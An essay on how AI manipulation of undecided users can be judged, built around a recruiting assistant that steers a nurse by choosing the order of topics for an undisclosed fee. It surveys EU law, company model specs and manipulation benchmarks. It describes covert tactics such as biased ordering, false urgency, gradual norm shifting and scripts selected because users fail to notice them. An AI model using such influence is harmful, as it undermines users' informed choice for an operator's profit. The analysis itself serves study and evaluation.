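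A critic in the same discussion distinguishes the user inside the thought experiment from the user outside it. The critic considers a system that searches for the conversation that will produce the most ponies without the user ever calling it manipulation. Judging from outside, the critic expects severe manipulation, though the user having the conversation would disagree. The system might steer the user away from asking the awkward question, or arrange for someone else to ask it.

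This can happen without a very capable system. Suppose the operator tests 50 scripts, discards every one that more than 1% of nurses call manipulative, and then uses whichever remaining script produces the most recruits. If some scripts work by influencing nurses in ways they don't notice, this procedure tends to favour those scripts, because nurses are less likely to call them manipulative.

The reader who made the proposal replies that a system whose goal really was to respect the user's standard would use all its intelligence to do so, and wouldn't look for ways around it. That would meet the objection if developers could build such a system. It doesn't help with a system whose training rewards recruits and merely penalises complaints, and the nurse's assistant is closer to that kind.

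Byrnes also worries that an AI system may gradually change people's judgments about which kinds of influence are good. He recommends asking people to judge an influence before it happens, so that a brainwashed person's gratitude doesn't count in its favour, but this doesn't prevent gradual change. In January, the nurse might accept an assistant that mentions the agency once a week and reject one that mentions it every day. By March she has got used to three mentions a week, and daily mentions no longer bother her. By June she lets the assistant choose which friends' messages she sees first. She approved each step beforehand, though in January she would have rejected the result.

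Holding the assistant to her January standards would prevent this, but it would also preserve any mistakes in them. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences. If he starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them. Standards for influence can be unhealthy too. Someone who grew up in a closed religious group may believe that any outsider who raises doubts is manipulating her, and an assistant that followed her standard would help the group keep her.

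### Whether she would trust her later judgment

A different suggestion in the comments on Byrnes's essay starts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which concerns how far we should trust our own future opinions. Usually we expect to know more later and would adopt our later opinion now if we knew it. We wouldn't do this with opinions formed while drunk or after someone had gaslit us. The commenter calls a change "legitimate" if it passes this test. Many people avoid heroin, although they expect they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change in themselves as legitimate.

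Suppose someone tells the nurse beforehand that starting the conversation with her career will make her put career first, and that starting with home will make her put home first. She can't adopt both conclusions now, and she has no reason to trust one more than the other, so neither conversation satisfies the principle. But a conversation with a friend fails for the same reason, and so might any process that helps her decide, because she doesn't expect to discover an answer that already exists. The principle works better for changes of mind that correct a mistake than for those that settle an open question.

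### Directing the change herself

Nora Ammann, whose work on legitimate value change Carroll and colleagues cite, judges a change by how it comes about, not by which values result. On her provisional account, legitimacy depends on how far the person determines the process and whether they can still slow, stop or redirect it. The change is legitimate if someone suspects he is missing something in jazz and keeps going to concerts until he loves it, but not if a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure to make him love it. Ammann considers it unclear whether the change is legitimate when a recommendation algorithm leads someone to love jazz.

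The nurse is closer to the unclear case. She began the conversation and could have ended it at any time, but she couldn't redirect it well without knowing that the order of topics mattered. We can therefore use Ammann's criterion to criticise the operator for not telling her this, without deciding which job she should have taken. The man's music lessons are also acceptable under the criterion, since he can stop going.

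Influence can weaken this control as well. A convert may be free to leave a cult but not want to. One answer is that the criterion concerns what she can do, not what she wants to do. An evaluator could check part of this by, for example, posing as a user, asking the assistant to change the order halfway through or to drop the subject for a month, and seeing whether it complies. But that tests only the assistant. The nurse may be unable to use the control she has if she has come to feel that doubting her vocation would betray her patients.

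Her standards may also be indeterminate. Few people have thought about whether a company may choose the order in which they hear true things. Suppose 25 of 100 nurses object when researchers ask whether an assistant may start wherever it thinks best, and 80 object when asked whether it may start with whatever earns its operator a fee. The two questions describe different policies, so the gap alone doesn't show that anyone's standards are unsettled. To find that out, the researchers would have to describe the same policy in several fair ways. A nurse who objects every time has given the operator a definite limit, even if she doesn't know which job she wants. If her answer changes with the description, the operator can't learn her standard by asking once, and whoever writes the question has some influence over what her standard becomes.

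## What do AI laws and tests measure manipulation against?

Lawmakers, AI companies and researchers need a baseline before philosophers agree on one, so they have chosen their own. Some compare a system's conduct with what the user says she values. Others ask whether her choice was informed, whether she was harmed, which tactics the system used, or how far her opinion moved. Most of them seem to assume that the user already knows what she wants.

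### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban, in Article 5(1)(a), into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
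3. The techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, so that she takes one she would not otherwise have taken.
4. Her distorted behaviour causes significant harm to her or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly, partly because of these fines, but its guidelines don't bind the courts.

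The nurse's assistant clearly meets the first condition. On the second, the Commission counts a technique as subliminal if the person remains unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on her decisions or her "value- and opinion-formation". But its examples are mostly stimuli such as images that flash past too quickly to notice, whereas the nurse heard every word. The order of topics fits better under "purposefully manipulative" techniques, which typically exploit cognitive biases or situations that make people easier to influence. A system that picked up such a technique in training can fall under the ban even if no human intended the manipulation, unless the behaviour was incidental and the provider took suitable precautions. So an operator that trained its assistant to increase the number of recruits couldn't escape the ban just by showing that nobody had thought about the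 order.

The third condition is the most useful for someone whose values are still forming. The European Commission says that to make an informed decision, a person must know the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their own behaviour. The nurse knew about the jobs and the fee, but not that the order of topics could change what she cared about. Her decision was therefore not informed, whether she moved or stayed, and we can say so without ranking her career against her home. The operator can't defend itself by saying that everything it told her was true, because the EU's top court has held that even accurate information may mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision.

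But the same condition requires a decision she "would not have otherwise taken", so it also depends on what she would have decided without the influence. The Commission makes this easier to prove by borrowing from consumer law. An authority need only show that the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the group it targets. This average person is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, and the authority judges how she would react instead of using a statistical test.

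The result then depends heavily on how the authority describes the group. If it considers nurses in general, the average nurse may know what she wants and hardly notice the order of topics, so an assistant that steered only the undecided might pass. If it considers undecided nurses, the order could matter a great deal. The Commission does let authorities examine specific individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised, which would probably help here.

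The nurse's complaint fails most clearly on harm. The Commission considers physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and asks how severe it is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. None of this describes taking a job she likes in another city. A lonely first year there might count as psychological harm, but so might years of frustration if she had stayed at home and never run a ward. To say which life harmed her, an authority would have to decide how much each loss matters.

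The European Commission is more willing to judge what is good for people when their health is at stake. In one of its examples, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking falls outside the ban because the health benefits outweigh temporary discomfort. That seems reasonable for smokers who want to quit. But another smoker may never have settled how much he values the pleasure compared with a longer life, and the chatbot could settle it for him without his noticing and without violating the ban. Other laws might still prohibit this. EU consumer law, for example, does not require significant harm, though it covers only commercial practices.

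The Act's explanation of the ban, on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, begins with techniques that persuade people "to engage in unwanted behaviours". But by the time the nurse moves, she wants to move. Her earlier self was undecided, so the move wasn't clearly unwanted then either. If it was somebody else who didn't want her to move, the baseline isn't hers.

Nobody knows how a court would handle such a case. A year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement of it.

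### Company rules

Companies also write rules for their own models, and these can cover conduct that no regulator would fine. Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). A passage quoted in thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* shows that it treats avoiding manipulation as part of honesty. Under the January 2026 text, Claude may influence people with evidence, sound arguments and relevant appeals to emotion, but not with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Because this rule is about tactics, it can apply to the nurse before she has made up her mind.

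Other parts of the constitution do depend on what she wants. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to consider a user's immediate desires, the "final goals" behind the request and the user's long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic. The nurse's immediate desire is for advice and her final goal is presumably to choose well, but neither favours one job over the other, and she might flourish in either.

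They also ask Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life, and an operator's right to make reasonable product decisions without justifying them. These two rights could conflict in her case. Suppose the operator instructs the model to discuss career before home but doesn't tell it about the fee. The instruction looks like an ordinary product decision, since many careers advisers would start with career. A model could conscientiously follow the rule about tactics and still discuss the topics in the order the operator wants, because only the operator knows why it chose that order.

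OpenAI has changed its baseline several times. *Introducing the Model Spec*, the company's first public description of how its models should behave, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Taken literally, this forbids changing opinions, even with good reasons, and it is unclear how it applies to someone who hasn't made up her mind. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a later version, under which models should help users make "their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. The second half of that rule works better for the nurse than the first, because she may not have a best decision of her own, but the operator certainly has an agenda.

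In October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also ruled out using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. A year later, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

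An evaluator could test an ability like this without knowing the nurse's ranking, by asking her before and after the conversations to give the best case for each job and say what would change her mind. If in January she could argue for staying but by March could see no case for it, the assistant would have weakened her ability to choose. But people who commit to something often lose interest in the alternatives, and we don't usually think this is bad for them. The test would also give no grounds for objecting to the operator choosing the profitable order if both orders left her equally able to argue either side.

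Under the new Spec, models also use earlier conversations and memories to understand people's intentions and preferences, according to Newsroom America. This makes sense when someone's preferences existed before those conversations. But after six weeks of career-first advice, the nurse's record would show a woman who puts her career first. A model that acted on this preference would be treating its own influence as evidence of what she wants.

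Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, addresses much larger effects. In September 2025 the company added a capability level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. The level therefore depends on both the size of the change and the harm it does. Suppose an assistant led 140,000 people out of a million to put their careers first. That would be a very large effect on what people value, but it would probably not reach this level if nobody could say those people were worse off.

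### Tests with simulated users

Researchers usually test a model by having another model play the user, and they have to decide what that user values. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) ran 3,000 such tests on each of 25 models, covering six behaviours that support people's agency. In the "Avoid Value Manipulation" tests, the user states a very unusual value and must choose between it and something more conventional. For example, he might care a lot about palindromes and have to give up money to get one. A model scores well if it accepts the value and helps him follow it. It loses points if it steers him towards the money or offers unrequested arguments against his value.

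In early trials, Sturgeon and colleagues found that models refused requests that seemed harmful. They chose odd values to measure respect for the user's values separately from those refusals. A love of palindromes, for example, is inoffensive, and few models would share it. Their results suggest that this kind of respect differs from other support for agency, since Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation.

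The test is of little use in the nurse's case because she has no stated value. Sturgeon and colleagues tried users who lacked particular values but settled on users who state one, which makes scoring much easier because the evaluator can compare the reply with that statement. But if the nurse remarked in the second week that perhaps her career did come first, a model that immediately built on this would score well. A model that asked whether she was sure, or mentioned the people she would miss, as a friend might, would lose points. An undecided person often needs unsolicited counterarguments, even if they may be an imposition on someone who has decided.

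Another part of the benchmark, "Defer Important Decisions", fits the nurse's case better. The user asks the model to make a major life decision for him and says he will act on the answer. The model should leave the decision to him. In early trials, models did so so consistently that Sturgeon and colleagues had to add reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. The nurse's assistant could lose points for telling her to take the promotion, regardless of her values. But it would pass if it brought up her career first and never recommended anything.

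Other researchers look for particular tactics. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, June 2026) tests assistants in 1,000 scenarios, 200 of them about life planning. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, plays the user for four turns. A judge then scores the assistant from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics, including fabrication, false urgency, emotional blackmail and fostering dependency. The judge also sees the assistant's private reasoning, which can reveal a hidden aim.

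Four of the 13 models tested averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150. Scores were highest in scenarios about life planning, consumer advice and civic participation. The nurse's question is about life planning, so models seem fairly prone to manipulative tactics on that subject. Two of the 15 tactics, flatly denying facts and doubling down on falsehoods, never appeared in 13,000 conversations. Models tended to use subtler methods, such as obscuring matters or getting users to see their situation differently.

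With a list of tactics, a judge can assess manipulation even when a person's values are unsettled. If the assistant invents a Friday deadline for the promotion, that is false urgency whether or not the nurse has decided what she wants. But the choice of order isn't on the list. A judge might count it as getting her to see things differently, but any adviser who helps an undecided person does some of that. One could add biased ordering as a sixteenth tactic, though a system that had learned to influence people by trial and error could presumably find another tactic that isn't listed.

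Yue and colleagues also score how well the simulated user resists, from 0 for complete capitulation to 1 for full independence. Average resistance was much lower where manipulation scores were higher, with a correlation of about −0.89. The correlation is less informative if the same judge scored both, since a conversation that looks manipulative will probably also look like one in which the user gave in. The resistance score also reintroduces a baseline, because a user at 0 has abandoned her "original boundaries". The nurse had a boundary about money but none about how to weigh career against home, so she could keep all her boundaries and still end up with whichever value the operator preferred.

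### How far opinions move

Experiments with real people don't require researchers to decide in advance what a simulated user wants. Researchers usually measure participants' opinions before and after they talk to an AI system. The difference shows how far an opinion moved, but not whether the system distorted it.

Suppose a chatbot argues covertly against one group's views on an economic policy for two months, and their opinions move by 2 points on a 100-point scale. It argues openly with another group in a single conversation, and their opinions move by 20 points. Most people would say the covert argument was the manipulative one, but if we measured manipulation only by how far opinions moved, the open conversation would count as ten times as manipulative.

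An average shift also doesn't show why each person moved. One person may move 20 points because she discovers that a policy would double her rent, and another may move 1 point because of an invented statistic. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need something like Tarsney's comparison with what each person would endorse on reflection, which works only if there is a definite answer to what that person would endorse.

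*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) used opinion shifts more informatively. In the experiment, 488 people sought advice from an AI agent with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that pointed out the agent's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the agent's objective than those of people without the interface.

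The comparison suggests that much of the agent's influence depended on people not noticing what it was doing. We could run the same experiment on the nurse's case by explaining the effect of the order to half the users beforehand. Suppose that, among users who heard about career first, 70% of the uninformed but only 52% of the informed prioritized their careers. The operator would then be relying heavily on users not knowing about this effect, and we could tell this without knowing which priority was right for any of them.

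Smith and colleagues also found that people who saw the warnings considered the agent less ethical and less reliable. Both groups talked to the manipulative agent, so the experiment doesn't show how much the same warnings would have put people off honest advice. If a warning makes people distrust everything an adviser says, both good and bad reasons will sway them less. The researchers could treat a shift towards the agent's objective as bad because they had chosen a harmful objective. Neither of the nurse's possible priorities is harmful, so a smaller shift in her case wouldn't necessarily be an improvement.

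### Choosing a standard for undecided users

The table applies each standard to two of the nurse's cases. In the first, the assistant lies about staffing on the new ward, and she moves. In the second, the original career-first conversation, she knows about the fee but not about the effect of the order.

| Standard | Lie about staffing | Career-first conversation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated values | No verdict, as she has stated none | No verdict | Protects whatever value she states first |
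| Informed choice | Counts against the assistant | Counts against the assistant | A notice may satisfy it without weakening the influence |
| Harm | Only if the job harms her | Permitted | Permits covert influence on what she values |
| Tactics | Counts against the assistant | Permitted unless the order is on the list | Misses new tactics |
| Size of the shift | Counts against the assistant | Counts against the assistant | Also condemns good teaching and honest advice |

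I think informed choice is the best of these for someone who is undecided. It catches both cases, and a friend who hadn't chosen the order of topics for a purpose could meet it by answering honestly if she asked. It is weaker against influence that works even when people know about it, as the order of topics might. A regulator could at least require the assistant to explain the effect at the start of the conversation, rather than in terms of service that hardly anyone reads, and check afterwards whether users had understood.

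Harm makes more sense as a threshold for large fines than as a definition of manipulation. A court should be slow to fine a company 7% of its turnover because its assistant talked about wards before houses. But if developers treat the legal threshold as the whole standard, they would have no reason to care how a harmless product forms people's values.

Researchers could also directly test how assistants treat undecided users. Sturgeon and colleagues' method would allow a simulated user who says that she loves her work and her home and has never had to choose between them. The assistant could lose points for telling her which she had really cared about all along, for treating her first passing remark as a decision and building on it, or for never letting her choose where to start. Its score would not depend on which job she took. Four turns would be far too few for this, because the nurse's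 values changed over several weeks, and even a longer simulation would only be a guess about how real people come to care about things.

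## Should the concept of manipulation be given up?

A law can fix a standard for manipulation without settling what manipulation is. A more radical response to the missing baseline is to stop using the concept. People who come close to recommending this have made at least three different claims:

- Manipulation has no sharp boundary (the vagueness claim).
- The concept has no application where a person's values are indeterminate (the gap claim).
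- The fact that an influence is manipulative never explains why it is wrong (the idleness claim).

A concept can be vague without being idle. "Tall" has no sharp boundary, and nobody wants to stop using it. The concept of manipulation might not apply to the order of the nurse's topics and still explain what is wrong with lying to her about staffing. So the best reason for giving it up would be the claim that it is idle. Vagueness would be enough only if we needed the concept for something that requires precision, such as building an AI system that will never manipulate anyone.

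### Byrnes's case

*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* discusses that job. Byrnes studies how to make a future AI system safe if its motives resemble human ones. Such a system would want people to feel good and would also want to respect their norms and preferences. He worries that the first desire would gradually override the second. A system that wanted everyone in permanent bliss could obey current norms while slowly shifting them, until people asked for the bliss themselves. A precise definition of manipulation might prevent this if the definition stayed fixed as the system's understanding grew. Byrnes calls such a definition a "True Name", a phrase he takes from the AI researcher John Wentworth, and he doubts that manipulation has one.

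Byrnes begins with how people ordinarily explain behaviour. When someone reaches for her coffee, we can't predict each movement, but we can predict that she will drink it. We say she wants the coffee, and we explain no further. Byrnes thinks this makes a person's will seem like a cause with no causes of its own. We then say someone else has manipulated her when her action seems to come from that person's will instead of her own. If a stranger lies to the nurse about what a button does and she presses it, his will seems to be the real cause, and she seems to be his instrument.

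But every will has causes. The causes of the nurse's will include her training, her sister, her hormones and what she read last week, and the assistant's choice of topics is another. If identifying manipulation requires tracing an action back to an uncaused will, it can't be done.

Byrnes adds that people tend to say "counsel" when they like an influence and "manipulation" when they don't. People who become good at changing what others want usually think of themselves as inspiring or charismatic, which is why a famous self-help book is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. An AI system that sincerely wanted to avoid manipulation might similarly see everything it did as helpful advice.

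He also looks for a better definition in technical work on AI. Earlier sections covered two candidates, the no-influence case and the adviser who doesn't mind what people decide. Another comes from Abram Demski, who suggests we recognise an agent when we can predict its results better than its methods, as a novice can predict that a grandmaster will win but not how. Byrnes objects that someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips could still pursue them in clever and surprising ways, so this test would miss the brainwashing. A rule against large impacts fails because good advice can also change a person's life. Game theory can explain why communities punish certain conduct, but it usually takes people's ultimate goals as given.

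Finally, a system that models people very well may stop finding the concept of manipulation meaningful. A programmer writing an interface doesn't wonder whether she is letting the code be itself. If a system could predict the nurse's response to every possible sentence, it might see her much as the programmer sees the code. One could reply that people get by with intuitions they know to be wrong. The moon seems to follow us as we walk at night, yet NASA can still plot a course to it. Byrnes answers that NASA plots the course with physics and ignores the intuition. A system that planned with an accurate model of people might likewise plan without the concept of manipulation.

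He presents all this as his current guess. Most of it supports a demanding version of the vagueness claim, on which no definition is precise enough for a powerful system to follow safely. The point about approval is closer to the idleness claim, since a word that only expresses disapproval can't justify that disapproval. The gap claim is closer to his starting point, that human goals are under-determined. He notes that a system that wanted only paperclips would have a simple reason to resist manipulation, because there would be fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them. People often don't know what they want in the long run, and when they object to manipulation, they are partly expressing a preference about how they find out.

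### Replies to Byrnes

Several readers answered Byrnes in the comments. One described deception without mentioning free will. The lie about staffing fits that description, since the nurse believes it and so serves the operator's preferences instead of her own. Byrnes replied that free will could have shaped what the word means to people even if they don't think about it in each case. He also said he hadn't meant to prove that no definition exists. We can be sure socks exist without being able to define "sock", but he wants people to be less sure about manipulation.

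The reader seems to be right about deception. But the description refers to the target's preferences, so it still needs a baseline, even though it doesn't rely on free will.

Another reader keeps the idea of tracing an action to its source but drops the uncaused will. On this view, I act freely when the most important explanation of my action ends in my own psychology and not in someone else's scheming. This helps with the nurse, because a large part of why she came to put her career above her home, and not the reverse, is that an agency pays the operator a fee. If a friend had happened to mention the patients first, that part of the explanation would be chance. However, which explanation is most important depends on what we want to know, and the operator is hardly part of the answer if we ask why she cares about patients at all.

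A third reader proposes evolutionary fitness as the standard. Persuasion would then be counsel when it increases the target's fitness, and manipulation when it reduces her fitness and increases the persuader's. This supplies a baseline, but the nurse has no reason to accept it, because the number of grandchildren she would have in each city has no bearing on her complaint.

Byrnes tells readers who want to rescue the ordinary concept that a muddled concept can exist alongside a precise one that captures much of it, and that arguing about whether the muddled one "really" meant the precise one all along is pointless. This is fair, but it weakens the case for giving the concept up. If a precise concept captures most of what we wanted from the ordinary one, we can use it and keep the word "manipulation".

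Other readers accept that manipulation is vague but deny that this matters much. One points out that there are clear cases, and another thinks people can settle the rest with a judgment call. The result might not be the future we want most, but we could still like it a great deal. Byrnes's worry about gradually shifting norms applies here too, though he isn't sure how serious it is, because the part of the system that cares about norms might notice the pattern and object. Judgment calls look adequate for present purposes. Courts decide what is "reasonable" every day, and a company accused of manipulation rarely has the power to change what the judge means by the word.

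One participant describes, with low confidence, a more precise proposal from ARC Theory, an AI alignment research team. Each action the system might take would lead to a different later version of the person. The system takes an action only if the judgments of those later versions, combined in some suitable way, favor it. Suppose an advertisement could persuade anyone to let the system fill the world with paperclips. Nearly all the other later versions of the person would hate that result, so the system doesn't show the advertisement.

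The nurse's case is harder because her later selves disagree about the career-first conversation. The verdict therefore depends on how we weight them, as it did when we averaged over orders of topics. The participant's own example also depends on weights. If a single experience would raise how much someone cares about cats by 1, and no experience would lower it, she might end up 0.5 higher, but only if we give equal weight to her having the experience and never having it. So even a definition this structured doesn't settle the nurse's case.

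Wentworth gives a reason to think that a True Name exists. A general intelligence probably solves a large problem by dividing it into smaller ones and giving each to a different part of itself. If the parts could pursue their subgoals by taking one another over, they would do so constantly and the whole would never finish anything. Any intelligence that works must therefore have some way to keep its parts from subverting one another, and that might be the precise concept Byrnes is looking for. Wentworth admits that the argument doesn't show what the concept is.

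Byrnes illustrates the idea with someone who has ten minutes to dry a wool sweater before going out. The dryer's hottest setting would dry it in time but would also shrink it. Why doesn't the part of her working on the drying just delete the goal of looking nice? Byrnes answers that minds don't have such separate parts. The person thinks about the dryer with the evening still at the back of her mind, as someone looking at one corner of a painting still has a sense of the rest. Wentworth replies that the real danger is that the drying takes over her attention, and that people do get so absorbed in a subgoal that they forget its purpose. Byrnes agrees, but says they usually notice afterwards and learn from it. The only lesson he draws for AI is the familiar one that a system should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and learn from its mistakes.

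Even if Wentworth is right, the nurse may be no better off. The part that dries the sweater has a task, so we can say when something has diverted it, but the nurse has no ranking of career and home from which the assistant could divert her. A definition that came from studying the parts of a mind might therefore refute the vagueness claim without refuting the gap claim.

### Keeping the concept without a definition

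Some philosophers think the concept of manipulation has no definition but see no need to give it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Felicia Ackerman's 1995 view that the word has "combinatorial vagueness". Unlike "tall", which is vague along a single scale, "manipulation" is connected with deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, playing on non-rational impulses and several other features, none of which is necessary or sufficient.

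Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, reaches a similar view by testing definitions against examples. In one, a man wants his boss to be furious with a colleague. He reports a blunder accurately, but waits a few sentences before saying that someone else was responsible. The boss immediately blames the colleague, and stays somewhat angry even after hearing the truth. Everything the man says is true, but he manipulates his boss through the order in which he says it. Cohen also counts it as manipulation to mention an option first in order to make people more likely to choose it, which is close to what the assistant did.

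Cohen argues in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025) that these cases belong together because we see the influence in each as operating a machine. He calls this "mechanification" and lists ten criteria that contribute to it. The more of them an influence meets, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation.

The operator meets several of the criteria whatever the nurse values. It acts in its own interest, uses her to further its plan, and influences her in a way she can't easily see. She also has little reason to expect an adviser to arrange her thoughts according to who is paying. The criterion about the effect on her probably needs a baseline, and the one about subverting her rational control may need one too, but the others could be enough to make the influence manipulative. A friend who mentioned the patients first because they came to mind meets hardly any of the criteria.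 If Cohen is right that manipulation has no necessary conditions, the concept can still apply when one or two criteria can't be used, so the gap claim is not true in general.

The drawback is that, for Cohen, perception determines which combinations are enough. The operator can say that it sees good advice where its critics see a machine being operated, and after six weeks the nurse may agree with the operator. Byrnes's argument adds the difficulty that all influence, including the best teaching, might look like operating a machine to a system that predicted people perfectly. One answer is that knowing how something works differs from treating it as a mechanism, since an optician knows how the nurse's eyes work and still asks her which lens is clearer.

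Cohen's position also gives some support to the idleness claim. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that manipulation isn't inherently wrong or even inherently bad. It often serves as a "social lubricant", for example when someone soothes another person's insecurities so that they can talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people ordinarily use the word partly to criticise. Even with a neutral concept, we would still need to ask what makes the wrongful cases wrong.

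### Answering the moral question without a definition

Gibert's *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023) is about what makes manipulation wrong. A common answer is that it makes the target reason worse. Gibert's counterexamples include a basketball player who taunts an opponent for playing safe so that he tries reckless shots, and a saleswoman who shows a customer the suits before the ties so that the ties seem cheap. Both make someone reason worse, but Gibert thinks neither wrongs anyone. On her "Reductive View", manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right against interference. According to the abstract on Soziopolis, she doesn't mean a right to act autonomously.

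The saleswoman is uncomfortably similar to the operator, since both choose the order that pays. On Gibert's view, the difference must be in what each owes the other person. A customer knows that shop staff are there to sell. The nurse came for advice, and she may have a right that her adviser not use the conversation to earn a fee without her knowledge. If she has that right, the operator infringed it whichever job the nurse took, and the nurse can say so without defining manipulation.

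Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, thinks this is too quick. In another of Gibert's cases, Molly wants to date Tom, who isn't tall. She tells him truthfully that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer finds this ad hoc without a general theory of such rights, and doubts that any theory could forbid misleading people but allow manipulating them. We may even have a right against manipulation, and to find out, we would have to ask what manipulation is. Gibert also needs to explain why people so often complain about manipulation if it is never what they are really complaining about.

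Parmer suggests that the conventions of sport exempt the basketball player from a general rule. Police who lock up a hostage-taker owe him no apology, but locking people up is still wrong by default.

For the nurse, this dispute is mostly about who bears the burden of proof. If manipulation is wrong by default, the operator must find a convention that permits what it did, and advisers have no obvious one. If Gibert is correct, the nurse must identify which of her rights the operator infringed, which is harder when she can't say that she ended up somewhere she didn't want to be.

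Anne Barnhill suggested in 2022 that we examine whichever feature prompted the charge of manipulation, which in the nurse's case seemed to be the fee. But many honest brokers earn fees, and everyone who gives advice has to present options in some order, though few explain its effects. Each feature is fairly innocent alone. The complaint is that the adviser uses an effect the client doesn't know about to earn a fee. Barnhill can treat that combination as the feature to examine, but looking for such combinations is quite similar to how Ackerman and Cohen think we already use the concept of manipulation.

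In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein also doubts that one definition will cover everything. According to the encyclopedia, he proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, for which an approximate definition is enough. *Defining Manipulation* (2025), the book's first chapter, suggests that manipulation is influence that fails to respect a person's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". One of his test cases is a beach hotel that advertises rooms at $200 a night and leaves out $90 in compulsory fees. A court could forbid this without knowing how much any guest values the beach.

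The approximate definition applies less clearly to the nurse, who reflected for weeks with all the facts in front of her. The operator could say that it respected her capacity for reflection by giving her so much to reflect on. Her lawyer could answer, as Renzo might, that it used that capacity as a means of recruiting her. A legislature could avoid the argument by explicitly forbidding advisers to let undisclosed commercial criteria decide the order of topics. That would protect her even if philosophers never agreed whether the practice was manipulation.

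### What could replace it?

If we gave up the concept, we would probably ask more specific questions about each influence, starting with whether it harmed anyone. The EU's ban already includes this test, but the test misses the nurse's complaint and some cases where manipulation helps. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who has freely decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. She is better off, and the friend may have done the right thing overall, but it would still have been better to help her another way.

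Another candidate is domination, which political philosophers often understand as subjection to a power that someone else can use at will. This covers more of the nurse's situation, because the operator can change what she hears first whenever it likes and she has no way to check. But the operator would have the same power if it ignored the fee and chose the order at random, so domination explains why the arrangement is worrying but not why using it for profit was wrong. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, also denies that having power over someone necessarily involves disrespect. A surgeon has a great deal of power over an unconscious patient, but whether she disrespects him depends on how she uses it.

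Whether the person can undo the change also matters, but it affects how careful an influencer should be, not whether it has done anything wrong. If the nurse sells her house, loses touch with her friends and no longer sees why she valued them, the operator has taken a larger risk with her life than if the effect had worn off within days. But learning to read is also hard to undo, and people don't object to it. A fee-driven conversation would still be objectionable if its effect lasted only long enough for her to sign a contract.

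For AI systems, the most promising replacement for the concept of manipulation is a concern about one influencer shaping many people in the same way. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar consider objections to AI systems that use people's data to shape their behaviour, including that these systems are manipulative. They argue that the objections are stronger when applied to the structure of society than to a single interaction, and that the underlying problem is legitimacy.

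Suppose 10,000 undecided nurses would have split evenly over whether to put their careers first if they had talked to their own friends, but one assistant leads 9,000 of them to do so. Small towns might lose their nurses, and a company nobody elected would have decided what a profession cares about. A reader of Byrnes's essay compares a powerful AI system to a trusted translator who guides a bus full of strangers around Italy. There is no single trip they all really wanted, so the translator's preferences count for a lot. If one translator guided thousands of buses, most of the country might never see a visitor.

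This concern doesn't depend on any nurse's true values. It would remain even if every nurse were happy with the result, or if the operator had no fee and favoured careers out of conviction. But it can't replace the individual complaint, because an operator with only one user would have no influence on the profession, and that user could still object to how it treated her.

The remaining complaint is about the relationship between the nurse and the assistant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that manipulation, when it is immoral, violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. The nurse thought the assistant was helping her think, but it was also using her thinking to earn money without her knowledge. We can call this disloyalty, and the law on advisers could forbid it under that name.

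But disloyalty is too broad to replace manipulation, because an adviser who gossips about a client is disloyal without manipulating anyone. To distinguish the operator's disloyalty from gossip, we have to add that it worked by shaping how she reasoned without giving her any further reasons. Disloyalty is also too narrow, because it requires a relationship with recognised terms. Most people know roughly what a doctor or a broker owes them, but hardly anyone knows what a companion chatbot owes the teenager who talks to it every night, or what a video feed owes its viewers. Until those terms exist, "manipulation" is a useful word for the conduct they ought to address, even if its boundaries are vague.
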